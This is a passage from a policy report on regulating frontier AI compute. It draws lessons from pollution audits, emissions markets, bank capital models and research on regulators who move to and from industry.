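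Compliance barely rose. In one estimate in the supplement, it rose by 2.5 percentage points from a base of about 60 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits officials chose themselves. When officials used their own judgement, they visited half of the plants less than once a year, and might visit those they expected to be dirtiest ten times a year.

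Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by officials cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. This estimate comes from simulations with a model fitted to the trial, so it is less certain than the trial's direct result. They also found that officials had poor information about pollution, so better measurement would have helped them choose where to inspect.

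Random checks worked well in the audit trial, but they were testing whether auditors were honest, and auditors would have taken care over any reading they expected someone to repeat. Officials who know the plants are better than random selection at finding the worst polluters. A compute authority would probably want its staff to follow their suspicions, but also to make some random checks so that no developer could arrange to be left alone. Developers would try to influence how staff use their discretion, and the trial did not measure how often plants had done so.

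### Allowances that rest on meters

*Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment most similar to a compute allowance, a pollution market in the city of Surat. The regulator required 318 coal-burning plants to install meters that continuously recorded particulate emissions. A random draw put 162 plants in a market that capped their total emissions, and the other 156 stayed under the old rules.

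The regulator gave away 80 per cent of the permits and auctioned the rest, and plants could trade them. Every four to six weeks it compared each plant's permits with its emissions. A plant with too few permits paid twice the maximum permit price for each missing unit, out of a deposit it had made in advance. Plants in the market held enough permits 99 per cent of the time, whereas only 66 per cent had met the old standard before the trial. Their emissions were 20 to 30 per cent lower than the other group's.

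An earlier trial found that installing meters alone had no effect on emissions, because under the old rules only samples taken in person could justify a penalty. In the market, meter readings determined what a plant owed. If a meter stopped reporting, the regulator filled the gap with an estimate that grew harsher as more data went missing, so plants had good reason to keep their meters running.

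The regulator first set the cap at 280 tons a month by assuming that every plant ran at full capacity and polluted as much as the law allowed. Once it had real meter readings, it lowered the cap in steps to 170 tons. The first cap was therefore too high by a factor of 1.65, which is slightly more than a year of growth at 0.2 OOM per year.

Low permit prices also encouraged the regulator to tighten the cap, since they showed that cutting pollution was cheap. This is another example of the ratchet effect. No plant had much reason to hide its low costs, because there were about 160 in the market, but a frontier developer might, as one of only five.

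Plants in Surat also had no reason to inflate their past emissions, because the regulator allocated free permits in proportion to the capacity of each plant's heating equipment, which it had calculated before the market opened. An authority could likewise allocate compute allowances in proportion to the chips each developer already has, though this would favour the developers that had bought the most.

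The researchers were evaluating a market whose rules they had helped write. They also sat on its oversight committee, as did the head of the local textile processors' association. Gujarat has been setting up a second particulate market in Ahmedabad, according to SciDev.Net's *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter*.

### Which parts would work for frontier AI

Surat's lessons apply better to compute than to capability, because compute is a physical quantity. Once an authority had agreed on what to count, it could treat missing records as Surat treated missing readings, by assuming a high figure until the developer proved otherwise. It would need a law that let it impose penalties based on those records. It should also expect its first allowances to be wrong, and say in advance that it will correct them.

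An AI model's capability is harder to check than a chimney's pollution. Pollution varies from day to day, but two honest teams with the same equipment at the same chimney should agree on average. A second team could repeat an AI test even more exactly by using the same saved model, prompts, tools and computing budget. This would catch an evaluator who had invented a score, but not one who had chosen a setup that made the model look weak.

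If the second team chose its own setup, a different score might mean that the first team was lenient or just less skilled. Accuracy pay on the Gujarat model would then reward evaluators for guessing each other's choices. Rewarding the highest score that another team can reproduce would probably be better. An evaluator can easily produce a low score by not trying, but a model that completes a difficult task in front of witnesses must be capable of it. The authority would have to specify the effort and tools allowed, or evaluators would compete to find elaborate setups that no user would build.

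A lenient evaluator is harder to detect statistically when there are few models to test. Suppose that repeat tests of a model typically differ by 10 points, and that a lenient evaluator scores models 3 points too low. The authority would need about 44 repeat tests before the bias reached twice its standard error. With 15 frontier models a year, that would take three years if it repeated every test, and nearly 15 years at Gujarat's rate of one in five. But 15 models are few enough to recheck them all. The authority's own staff could do this, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, which is a more modest use of in-house evaluation capacity than running all the tests.

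Central payment transfers best to AI because it works the same way regardless of the number of evaluators. Random assignment would still stop a developer from picking the most lenient evaluator, but each developer would meet the same few evaluators repeatedly. A threat to remove an evaluator would also be hard to believe if only two remained. Audit firms in Gujarat could report honestly on the plants assigned to them while selling audits to other plants. In frontier AI, however, the assigned developer might well already be the evaluator's client, so the authority would have to restrict evaluators' other work for developers.

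Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an auditor of a frontier developer surely would. The laboratory evidence favors shorter assignments, since a long one gives an evaluator time to grow attached to the client. Duflo and colleagues also note that auditors in concentrated markets may guard their reputations more carefully, but they think recent American history shows that this is not enough without oversight.

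None of this works unless the authority can compel access. A developer that could legally refuse its randomly assigned evaluator would, in effect, be choosing its own again. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant that failed to submit an audit, yet about three in ten plants in the trial submitted none in a given year, some because they had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them.

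## Firms' reported figures compared with measured ones: carbon allowances and bank capital

Surat's regulator could correct its first cap because it had meters on the chimneys. European governments had no comparable measurements in 2004, when they decided how much carbon dioxide more than 10,000 power stations and factories could emit. They asked the companies for figures, much as American officials consulted drug makers when setting opioid production quotas. German bank supervisors took a similar risk in 2007 when they let large banks estimate how likely their own borrowers were to default and used those estimates to determine how big a safety buffer each bank had to hold. In both cases, researchers could later compare the firms' reports with what happened.

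### Carbon allowances from companies' own histories

The EU Emissions Trading System began with a three-year trial from 2005 to 2007. Each government wrote a national plan that gave every installation allowances, each permitting the emission of one tonne of carbon dioxide. Governments had reasonable figures for national emissions but not for the individual plants in the scheme, so they collected recent emissions data from industry and projected future emissions from it.

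*Over-Allocation or Abatement?* (Ellerman and Buchner, 2006) reports that companies mostly supplied this data voluntarily, and that tight deadlines left little time to verify it. Because allowances would depend on the data, companies had reason to settle any doubt in favour of a higher figure. Officials did cross-check the submissions, and companies had some interest in stopping competitors from inflating theirs. Definitions also differed between countries. Governments averaged two to six years of emissions, and the UK let companies leave out low years. In Eastern Europe, where industry was changing fast, governments relied more on forecasts.

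In May 2006 the European Commission published verified emissions for 2005. They were about 4 per cent below the allowances that installations had received.

| | Allowances, million tonnes | Verified emissions | Surplus or shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 13.5 | 6.6 | +51% |
| France | 150.4 | 131.3 | +13% |
| Germany | 495.0 | 474.0 | +4% |
| Spain | 172.1 | 182.9 | −6% |
| United Kingdom | 206.0 | 242.5 | −18% |
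| All 23 countries with data | 2,087.9 | 2,006.6 | +4% |

The price of an allowance had already fallen from €29.20 on Monday 24 April 2006 to €13.35 that Friday, as several governments announced that their emissions were lower than expected. The number of allowances had been public since mid-2005, so the surprise was about emissions. The week before, a trade newsletter had run the headline "CO2 price still too low". Traders, who had money at stake, had also misjudged emissions, so the governments' mistakes alone do not show that anyone had captured them.

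By 2007 the price of an allowance was below 20 cents, according to the French research institute Ifri. Companies could not save spare allowances for the next phase, as EDF's *Harvesting the Low Carbon Cornucopia* (2007) explains, so a surplus at the end of the trial was almost worthless. A small error had a large effect because the cap was close to what companies would have emitted anyway. A compute limit of 0.2 OOM a year would be far below current growth, so an error of 4 per cent would hardly loosen it.

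### Over-allocation or real cuts

A surplus of allowances can arise because a government issued too many or because companies cut their emissions. Ellerman and Buchner use "over-allocation" only for allowances above what installations would have emitted without the scheme, and they try to estimate its size in two steps.

Ellerman and Buchner first divided each country's net surplus of allowances by the total surplus at installations that had one. In Germany, some installations had 46 million spare allowances between them and others were 25 million short, so the net surplus was 21 million and the ratio was 0.45. A working market would produce this kind of mixture. In Lithuania, only three of 100 installations were short, and the ratio was 1.0. Cuts in emissions could hardly explain that, although a weak economy might explain some of it. Countries with a ratio above 0.6 had a combined surplus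 of about 100 million tonnes, or 5 per cent of the EU's allowances, and they treat this as roughly the upper limit of over-allocation. They admit that the 0.6 threshold is a matter of judgement.

They then estimated how far emissions had fallen. Companies had reported emissions of 2,078 million tonnes for a baseline period centred on about 2002. With economic growth and the usual gains in carbon efficiency, emissions without the scheme would have reached about 2,150 million tonnes in 2005. Verified emissions were 2,007 million tonnes, so companies seemed to have cut emissions by nearly 7 per cent.

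But this calculation starts from the companies' own baselines. If companies had overstated those by about 7 per cent, there would have been no cut. Ellerman and Buchner thought such a large bias unlikely, though they expected more bias in Eastern European baselines than in western ones. They concluded that the true cut was probably between 50 and 200 million tonnes. The range is wide because the baseline data were poor. An inflated baseline raises the limit and also makes the limit look more effective afterwards.

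Ellerman and Buchner (2008), using a second year of data, found an allowance surplus of about 3 per cent. Anderson, Di Maria and Convery (2009), in *Abatement and Allocation in the Pilot Phase of the EU ETS*, used historical industrial emissions to estimate what emissions would have been without the scheme. They too concluded that both over-allocation and real cuts in emissions had occurred.

Nobody can infer the companies' intentions from these totals, partly because governments had aims of their own. Power stations in western Europe were short of allowances as a group, while manufacturers had plenty, and Ellerman and Buchner think governments may have favoured manufacturers deliberately. The Commission also made governments cut 290 million allowances from their three-year plans. Otherwise, the yearly surplus would have been more than twice as large.

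### What changed once there were measurements

For the 2008 to 2012 phase, the Commission judged national plans against verified 2005 emissions. Governments still proposed generous totals based on convenient forecasts, but the verified data gave the Commission a firm basis for rejecting those forecasts, and it cut many of the totals.

Amendments in 2009 replaced the national totals with a single EU-wide cap from 2013. The cap falls by 1.74 per cent a year, a decline that continues by default (EDF, 2015). Manufacturers still receive free allowances, but the rules now multiply a plant's past output by a benchmark for its product, based on the most efficient tenth of plants in the EU. This prevents a steelworks with high past emissions per tonne of steel from receiving more allowances than a cleaner one of the same size, as it could under the trial's rules.

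Verification does not stop a company from emitting more now to earn larger allowances later, which is the ratchet effect in reverse. Anderson and colleagues report some "emissions inflation" during the trial, meaning emissions above what they would have expected without the scheme, though companies may have had other reasons for emitting more.

### How a default estimate sets a bank's capital

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders and retained profits, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. International rules from the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors, have required capital of at least 8 per cent of a bank's risk-weighted assets. A €100 loan with a risk weight of 100 per cent counts in full and needs €8 of capital. With a weight of 50 per cent, it needs €4.

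Under the older approach, an unsecured loan to a company nearly always had a risk weight of 100 per cent. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let a bank use its own model to estimate the borrower's probability of default within a year. A formula then turned that estimate into a risk weight. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) gives figures for loans close to the typical German one.

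| Reported probability of default | Risk weight | Capital for a €100 unsecured loan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 65% | €5.19 |
| 0.49% | 73% | €5.85 |
| 0.54% | 76% | €6.09 |
| Older approach, any probability | 100% | €8.00 |

A bank that reported 0.38 per cent instead of the true 0.54 per cent would save 90 cents of capital on each €100. Supervisors had to approve each model before a bank could use it for this purpose, and banks had to check their models against actual defaults every year. On paper, this process is stricter than the one for collecting carbon baselines.

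### The same borrower under two rules

Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks in the study adopted the new approach, because it was expensive. They moved their loans over in stages, as supervisors approved each model. Meanwhile, they reported default estimates for all their loans, including those still under the old rules, where the estimates had no effect on capital.

Behn and colleagues used this overlap to compare estimates for companies that had borrowed from two of these banks, where one bank's estimate affected its required capital and the other's did not. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same company would default in the next year. The estimates that affected required capital were 22 to 29 per cent lower. Correcting a typical estimate for that difference would raise the required capital by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent.

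Across all the loans of the 45 banks from 2008 to 2012, the comparison with actual defaults was worse:

| | Estimate affected capital | Estimate did not |
|---|---|---|
| Average reported probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Share that defaulted | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks reported less risk on the loans that turned out to be riskier. If the formula had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, 76 per cent more than they had to hold against the unsecured part of those loans. About 70 per cent of that shortfall came from the quarter of loans that banks rated safest. Banks put the average probability of default on those loans at 0.06 per cent, but 0.53 per cent defaulted.

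The understatement was also larger at banks with less capital to spare, which gained most from low estimates. The best evidence that banks knew about the risk is that they charged higher interest rates on the loans they reported as safer. However, part of the pattern could have an innocent explanation. When several banks compete for a borrower, the one with the most optimistic model may offer the best terms and win the loan. A bank could then end up with many loans whose risk it had underestimated, without anyone having deliberately lowered an estimate. Behn and colleagues cannot rule this out, and they state that they are not alleging fraud.

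The researchers also do not claim that banks captured the supervisors. A well-meaning supervisor could have missed the problem because it checked models one at a time, had data on fewer defaults than the researchers did, and did not see the interest rates. The problem was mainly in new loans. In 2009, banks' estimates were too low for loans from the year after the reform by about 0.8 percentage points more than for loans from the year before. Banks did not lower their estimates on existing loans when these came under the new rules, a change that would have been easy to spot. A compute authority that only looked for sudden changes in a developer's figures might miss a similar problem.

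The reform also helped the largest banks grow. The 45 banks increased their lending by about 9 per cent relative to the others, which could not afford the models. Similarly, an authority that granted larger allowances on the basis of elaborate technical submissions could favour the developers with the most staff to write them.

### Different banks, the same loan

In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) examined the default estimates that fifteen banks reported between 2010 and 2013 for large American loans, each made jointly by several banks. They compared each estimate with the median for the same loan in the same quarter. One bank's estimates were on average 25 per cent below the median, and another's were 69 per cent above it.

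Banks with less capital tended to report less risk. In the average loan portfolio, the gap in reported risk between weakly and strongly capitalised banks was as large as one percentage point, enough to change a typical loan's risk-weighted value by about a third. The same bank also reported lower risk when its own capital was lower, which makes it harder to attribute the pattern to a permanently optimistic culture at some banks. The link was stronger for privately held borrowers, for which there is less public information to check a bank's reports against.

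This design can show which banks' estimates differ from the rest, but not which estimates are right. If all fifteen banks had understated risk equally, the comparison would not have detected it. Some banks were also still in a trial period when their estimates did not yet set their capital, though they knew the estimates soon would. Banks often disagree honestly about risk, too. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues trace differences between banks' estimates to their models and private information as well as their incentives.

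The two studies also disagree about where the bias is greatest. Behn and colleagues found the most understatement among the safest borrowers because, they argue, the capital formula is steep there, so a small reduction in the risk estimate saves a lot of capital. Plosser and Santos found a stronger effect among riskier borrowers because, they argue, the formula is flatter there, so a bank needs a larger reduction to save the same amount. The studies measured bias differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. But if one motive can explain both patterns, neither pattern is strong evidence for it. Both studies found that banks short of capital report less risk, and this result is more convincing.

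### The output floor

The Basel Committee responded in December 2017 by limiting how much a bank can gain from using its own models. The committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) cites studies that found that banks' risk-weighted assets differed by more than the riskiness of their loans could explain. Under the output floor, a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5 per cent of what the supervisors' standard method would give. The committee also set minimum values for the default estimates and stopped banks from using models for some kinds of asset.

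Suppose a bank has €100 billion of company loans, all with a standard risk weight of 100 per cent.

| Method | Risk-weighted assets | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | €100 billion | €8.0 billion |
| Bank's own model | €49 billion | €3.9 billion |
| Bank's own model with the floor | €72.5 billion | €5.8 billion |

If the bank revised its model to give €40 billion, it would still need €5.8 billion of capital, so it would gain nothing from the lower figure. A bank whose honest figure was €80 billion could still gain by reporting €72.5 billion. The floor limits the damage from biased estimates but does not make banks report honestly. It also penalises banks whose loans really are safe, which gives them less reason to prefer safe borrowers.

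Behn and colleagues favour limits of this kind and doubt that models built by supervisors would have solved the problem, because banks would adapt to those too. But a floor needs political support to last. The committee planned to phase its floor in between 2022 and 2027, and the EU wrote it into law in June 2024, according to *Basel III*, a guide from the securities lending association ISLA. In March 2026 American regulators withdrew their 2023 plan for the Basel rules and proposed a new one, according to R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). Wilkes (2026), in *Europe's next chore*, writes that the American position rejects the floor and leaves the EU with difficult decisions. European banks can now argue that the floor puts them at a disadvantage to American ones, and developers under a national compute limit would make the same argument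 about foreign rivals.

### A verified baseline and a floor for compute

A verified baseline for compute would use records that someone other than the developer had produced or checked, such as cloud bills, chip deliveries and electricity readings from data centres. It would also need a single definition for every developer. A single definition matters more for compute than for carbon because compute grows so quickly. If a developer's compute grows fivefold each year, its average over the last two years is 60 per cent of the latest figure, while its average over six years is only 21 per cent. If the authority let developers choose between periods as different as those in the European plans, one developer could get almost three times the allowance of another with the same history.

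The authority could base allowances on compute use in a past year, which developers cannot change, but the records may be patchy. It could measure a future year properly, but developers would then have a reason to use more compute. A past year is probably the better choice if the authority issues only part of the allowance at first and the rest once it has checked the records. The European trial gave out its allowances before anyone had verified emissions and had no way to take back the surplus. European benchmarks would be harder to copy because AI training has no agreed unit of output comparable to a tonne of steel.

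Inspectors can check past compute, as they can carbon emissions. A developer's estimate of its efficiency gains, or of how well its safeguards will work, is closer to a bank's estimate of default risk, and the German results suggest that errors in such estimates could be much larger. A baseline 7 per cent too high would equal nearly eight weeks of growth at 0.2 OOM a year. An allowance wrong by the same proportion as German capital requirements, a factor of 1.76, would equal about 15 months of growth.

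A floor could limit that second kind of error. Suppose the authority counts efficiency gains and calculates, by its standard method, that better algorithms have doubled the value of compute since the baseline year. A planned run of 1 × 10^26 FLOP would count as 2 × 10^26. The developer submits tests showing a gain of only 20 per cent, which would reduce the count to 1.2 × 10^26. With a floor of 72.5 per cent of the standard figure, the authority would count the run as at least 1.45 × 10^26. If the allowance were 1.3 × 10^26, the developer would have to shrink the run by about a tenth, although by its own figures the run would be under the allowance.

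The banks' percentage would be too lenient here, because it would let a developer's own estimate raise its physical compute by a factor of up to 1.38, or about eight months of growth at 0.2 OOM a year. With a floor of 90 per cent, the developer could gain less than three months. The floor should also apply to the total counted since the baseline year. If a developer could gain another factor of 1.38 every year, its compute would be five times the proper level after five years.

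The authority would need a standard method that did not come from developers, who would have every reason to lobby over it. Building one would require staff who could measure efficiency gains themselves, at least on models with public weights. The authority could use the same models to adapt Plosser and Santos's test, by asking every developer to estimate the efficiency gain in one public model and checking whether those closest to their limits gave the lowest figures.

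## Career records of regulators who come from industry or leave for it

A compute authority that wanted to measure efficiency gains itself would need people with the skills to do so, and most of them would have worked for a frontier developer or could expect an offer from one. Such movement is common in regulation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The revolving door at public utilities commissions* (2023), the researcher Jared Heern looked up the careers of all 818 US state utility commissioners who served between 2000 and 2020. A quarter had worked in the utility or fossil fuel industry. Of the 473 whose later careers Heern could trace, half went to an industry they had regulated or to related work such as consulting. These counts don't show whether the prospect of moving changed any decision.

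### Why a regulator might be lenient or strict

An official who wants a job in industry might go easy on the firms that could offer one, even without an agreement. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that both sides can learn what to expect from how earlier officials behaved and where they later worked. Rules against bribery are of little use here because there is no bargain for a whistleblower to report.

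The same ambition could also make officials stricter. If firms hire former regulators for their skill, officials gain by building that skill and showing it in tough cases. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, call this the human capital hypothesis. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, describe a less flattering version, "regulatory schooling", in which officials favour complicated rules because firms will later pay for someone who understands them. At a compute authority, this might produce a method of counting compute so complicated that every developer would need a former official to interpret it.

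Regulators who come from industry know where a firm is likely to hide a problem. They may also share the industry's outlook or feel loyal to former colleagues, even if they never intend to go back.

### Officials who leave

The clearest evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked just over a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. The office sends each application to a specialised group and assigns it roughly at random within the group, so examiners cannot pick easy applications from a favoured firm. The researchers could also compare how the same examiner treated different firms.

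Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to firms that later hired them, or roughly 8 to 12 more for every 100 applications. One innocent explanation is that an examiner came to admire a firm because its applications were good, and then applied to work there. Several other results count against this:

- Leniency extended to firms that did not hire the examiner but had offices in the same postal district as the one that did. In the strictest comparison, those firms received about 5 more patents per 100 applications.
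- Examiners who later left favoured firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to look for work. Examiners who stayed did not.
- The favouritism was strongest in years when law firms were hiring many examiners.
- Patents granted to future employers later received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations, which suggests that weaker applications had got through.

Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that none of this implies an explicit deal, since a tacit understanding or a social norm would produce the same pattern.

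Credit analysts sometimes join companies whose debt they have rated. In *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) compared these analysts' ratings with those of other agencies and found that the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before they moved. There was no sign that they inflated ratings for other companies. The effect was modest, roughly a tenth of a standard deviation by Tabakovic and Wollmann's account.

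Elisabeth Kempf's study of analysts at the rating agency Moody's, *The Job Rating Game* (2019), found more mixed results. The paper explains that theory alone does not settle whether the prospect of a job makes ratings more or less accurate. ProMarket reports that analysts who later left did no worse on average when they rated their future employers, but did worse on those ratings in their last year at Moody's. The hope of a good job may improve an analyst's work for years and bias it only near the end.

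Evidence on lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, mostly suggests that those who leave for private law firms are at least as tough as their colleagues. deHaan and colleagues followed 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether a criminal case followed, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive. About 31 per cent of the lawyers later joined private law firms. On average they were no more lenient than the others, and when their cases brought damages, the amounts were higher.

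SEC lawyers who left for firms specialising in defence against the agency had been even tougher. Compared with those who joined a typical firm, lawyers who joined one at the 75th percentile of specialisation had cases with 28 per cent higher damages and a roughly 7 per cent higher chance of criminal proceedings or of charges against the chief executive. This may be because able lawyers win more and receive better job offers, though deHaan and colleagues tried to control for ability. They also found a few signs of leniency. For example, lawyers charged fewer chief executives in their last year at the SEC, and damages were lower when the defence firm employed many former SEC lawyers.

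The study could not cover cases that the SEC decided not to bring. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at a watchdog group, raised this objection in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC* and said his group had found contacts between current and former staff long before cases reached litigation. Similarly, a study of a compute authority's published decisions would miss cases where an official never asked for a record.

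Lucca and colleagues collected about 34,000 career histories of current and former US bank regulators from a networking website. More regulators left for industry in periods and states with stricter enforcement, the opposite of what one would expect if officials were trading leniency for jobs. However, strict enforcement also gives banks a reason to hire people who understand it, so the result does not rule out favours to particular banks. Lucca and colleagues call this evidence "admittedly naïve to some extent".

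### Why the findings differ

*The good and bad of the revolving door depend on context* (2025) argues that the merits of the revolving door vary by agency. The settings of these studies differ in ways that should matter.

| Decision | Who sees it | Who hires the official | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent grant | The applicant's law firm and a busy supervisor | Law firms that file applications | More patents for future employers |
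| Credit rating | Investors, who can compare rival agencies | Companies that the analyst rates | Slightly higher ratings for future employers |
| SEC lawsuit | A court, the press and opposing lawyers | Law firms that defend companies | No leniency on average, and tougher results for some |

A patent examiner has a great deal of discretion. Supervisors must review every decision, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe their approval as mostly a rubber stamp. The applicant's law firm sees the examiner's name on the cover of each letter, so it knows who did it a favour and might return it, while few other people notice. An SEC lawyer, by contrast, works in public, where a weak case could damage the reputation that makes the lawyer worth hiring.

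The studies also measure different things. Tabakovic and Wollmann ask whether an official favours one firm over another, while deHaan and colleagues ask whether officials who leave are tougher or softer overall. Both results could be true of the same agency if ambitious staff worked hard on most cases and eased off on a few.

A compute authority's yearly allowance would be a public decision, but much of the work behind it would resemble patent examination. One or two evaluators might decide how long to keep trying to get a model to complete a task, or whether a new training method counted as an efficiency gain. Few outsiders could check their judgement, and the developer would know who they were. There would be perhaps five frontier developers, so an official who wanted to work at any of them would have reason to be lenient to all. Tabakovic and Wollmann's method, which compares an official's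 treatment of different firms, would not detect this leniency because there would be no less favoured firm to compare.

Seniority may matter too. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, consider the research on SEC staff inconclusive and focus on the agency's senior officials. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang (2025), in *Navigating the Revolving Door*, traced the careers of senior federal regulators and found that those who moved between the public and private sectors regulated more and enforced more strictly than those who did not. That comparison groups regulators who came from the private sector with those who left for it, so it does not show which move explains the difference.

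### Officials who arrive

Researchers have paid much less attention to people who come from industry. The best evidence concerns SEC accountants who check companies' financial statements. Many of these accountants used to work for a Big Four accounting firm. In *Conflicted Regulators*, Kubic, Toynbee and Silva (2024) examined over 19,000 reviews involving more than 250 accountants. They identified statements that companies later corrected and checked whether the reviewers had caught the errors.

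SEC review teams were about 30 per cent less likely to catch an error in a company's filings if a member had worked for the firm that audited the company. McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight* reports a wider gap from the published version of the study. Teams with such a member flagged errors 16 to 19 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for other teams. Reviewers who had worked for the auditor also asked fewer questions and gave way more easily. The study is observational, so the two kinds of team may have reviewed somewhat different filings.

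SEC reviewers who had come from accounting firms were checking their old employers' clients, so their connection to those companies was only indirect. They had no financial stake in the outcome, according to McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, and Toynbee suspects that their bias was unconscious. The bias was strongest in a reviewer's first three to five years at the SEC and weaker among those who had held another job between the accounting firm and the agency.

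Other evidence on regulators who come from industry is thinner. deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference in results for SEC lawyers who came from private law firms, but their sample had only 195 lawyer-case pairs. Colonnello, Koetter and colleagues (2023), in *The Reverse Revolving Door in the Supervision of European Banks*, studied 185 executives at 13 supervisory authorities. By a broad definition, 38.6 per cent had a background in finance. A bank's share price tended to rise when one of its former employees joined the board of its supervisor. Before the European Central Bank took over the supervision of large banks, banks whose supervisors had more former financiers on their boards also tended to hold less capital and grow faster, though the estimates are imprecise. Share prices reflect investors' expectations, and the researchers did not observe supervisory decisions.

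Cultural capture is even harder to measure. According to ProMarket, the law professor James Kwak named three routes to it: group identity, status and social ties. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak concedes that regulatory decisions always have many causes and that data on such ties are hard to find.

Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I just cannot get you out of my head*, tried to measure one of these routes with a survey of Dutch financial supervisors. They asked whether criticism of the financial sector felt like a personal insult, and whether respondents said "we" when talking about it. People who had worked longer in finance identified with it slightly more. The correlation was 0.17, so years in the industry accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation. Supervisors who identified more with finance also guessed that their boss would rate their performance lower, except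 where they identified strongly with their own profession. But that guess is a poor measure of leniency, and the survey was anonymous, so nobody could compare the answers with actual decisions.

Even the older evidence is open to dispute. Veltrop and de Haan cite a 1986 study of the Federal Communications Commission as showing that commissioners who came from industry were friendlier to industry throughout their careers as regulators. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) cites the same study as evidence that the commission had no bias towards industry.

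Cultural capture could be a serious problem in AI, where technical staff at the regulator and at developers may have trained together and remained friends. Former employees of a developer could also be unusually hard on it, since some people leave because they think the company is careless. An authority should probably worry about close ties that could bias its staff for or against a developer.

### How cooling-off periods work

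American law restricts former officials' activities more than their choice of employer. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the "Revolving Door" in Cabinet Departments* explains that the rules focus on attempts to influence former colleagues. According to Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors*, former officials may not represent private clients on matters they handled in office, and senior officials face an additional cooling-off period. Officials who are negotiating for a job with a firm must also recuse themselves from matters that affect it.

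The cooling-off period for senior staff lasts one year. In an example from Kalmenovitz and colleagues, an SEC attorney who joins a law firm may not write to the SEC for a client or attend a meeting with its staff, but she may advise colleagues who do. Under the same rule, a frontier developer could hire a senior official the day after she left and have her work on its next submission, as long as someone else delivered it.

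Many European bank supervisors go further and temporarily bar departing executives from any work for supervised banks. Colonnello and colleagues write that restrictions on people who join supervisors from banks are "hardly found". The SEC seems to apply an informal restriction to its new accountants. In their first year, they had a 3 per cent chance of reviewing a company that their old firm had audited, compared with 25 per cent in their second year. Given how long the bias lasted, one year looks too short. The American Accounting Association makes people wait five years before they review work from a former institution.

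Shares require a separate rule. Under US criminal law, officials may not take part in a matter that affects their financial interests, so an official who owns shares in a regulated company normally has to sell them or stay out of matters that affect it.

### What restrictions have achieved

Kalmenovitz and colleagues used salary data to test whether officials care about cooling-off periods. The one-year bar applies only to federal employees whose base salary reaches a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. They examined the records of 22 million employees and found salaries bunched just below the threshold in 33 agencies. They estimate that 49 per cent of the staff concerned accepted less pay to avoid the bar, giving up $6,400 on average.

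The SEC provided a further test because the bar did not apply there until the end of 2013. Bunching appeared only after that, and attorneys above the threshold, who now had fewer outside options, brought more enforcement actions. This is fairly good evidence that the prospect of an outside job had been making some of them lenient. It fits poorly with deHaan and colleagues' results, perhaps partly because the two studies cover different years and different kinds of work.

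Kalmenovitz and colleagues then used a model to estimate the effects of other rules. A two-year bar would reduce leniency by 0.5 per cent and the supply of recruits by 0.13 per cent. Abolishing the bar would increase leniency by 1.7 per cent and recruitment by 0.2 per cent. These effects are small partly because officials can stay below the salary threshold, and a longer bar would give them more reason to do so. A compute authority could avoid that problem by applying its bar to everyone who evaluates models or advises on allowances, whatever their salary.

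The experience of state utility commissions is less encouraging. *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011) found that commissioners in states with restrictions were less likely to take private jobs afterwards, as intended, but also had less expertise and served shorter terms. *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) used differences in when states introduced these laws, and found that the laws held down industrial electricity prices only temporarily. Prices are a crude measure of capture, since a commission can also favour a utility by tolerating poor service. Still, the laws seem to have affected who became a commissioner more clearly than what commissioners decided.

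Tabakovic and Wollmann are cautious for the same reason, even though they found the strongest evidence of favouritism. They warn that barring examiners from later jobs could put talented people off joining the patent office, and that the hope of such a job may make examiners work harder.

### Staff who move between developers and public AI bodies

Public AI institutes already recruit from developers. Jade Leung worked on governance at OpenAI before joining the British government in 2023, and became chief technology officer of what is now the UK AI Security Institute. Geoffrey Irving, who became the institute's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In the United States, Paul Christiano led a research team at OpenAI and then founded a nonprofit before becoming head of AI safety in 2024 at the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The US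 institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early 2025 and later joined Anthropic.

Officials who leave full-time posts do not always go to industry. The Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that Leung would step back from her full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. She would remain in government as the institute's vice-chair and as an adviser, and take up a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

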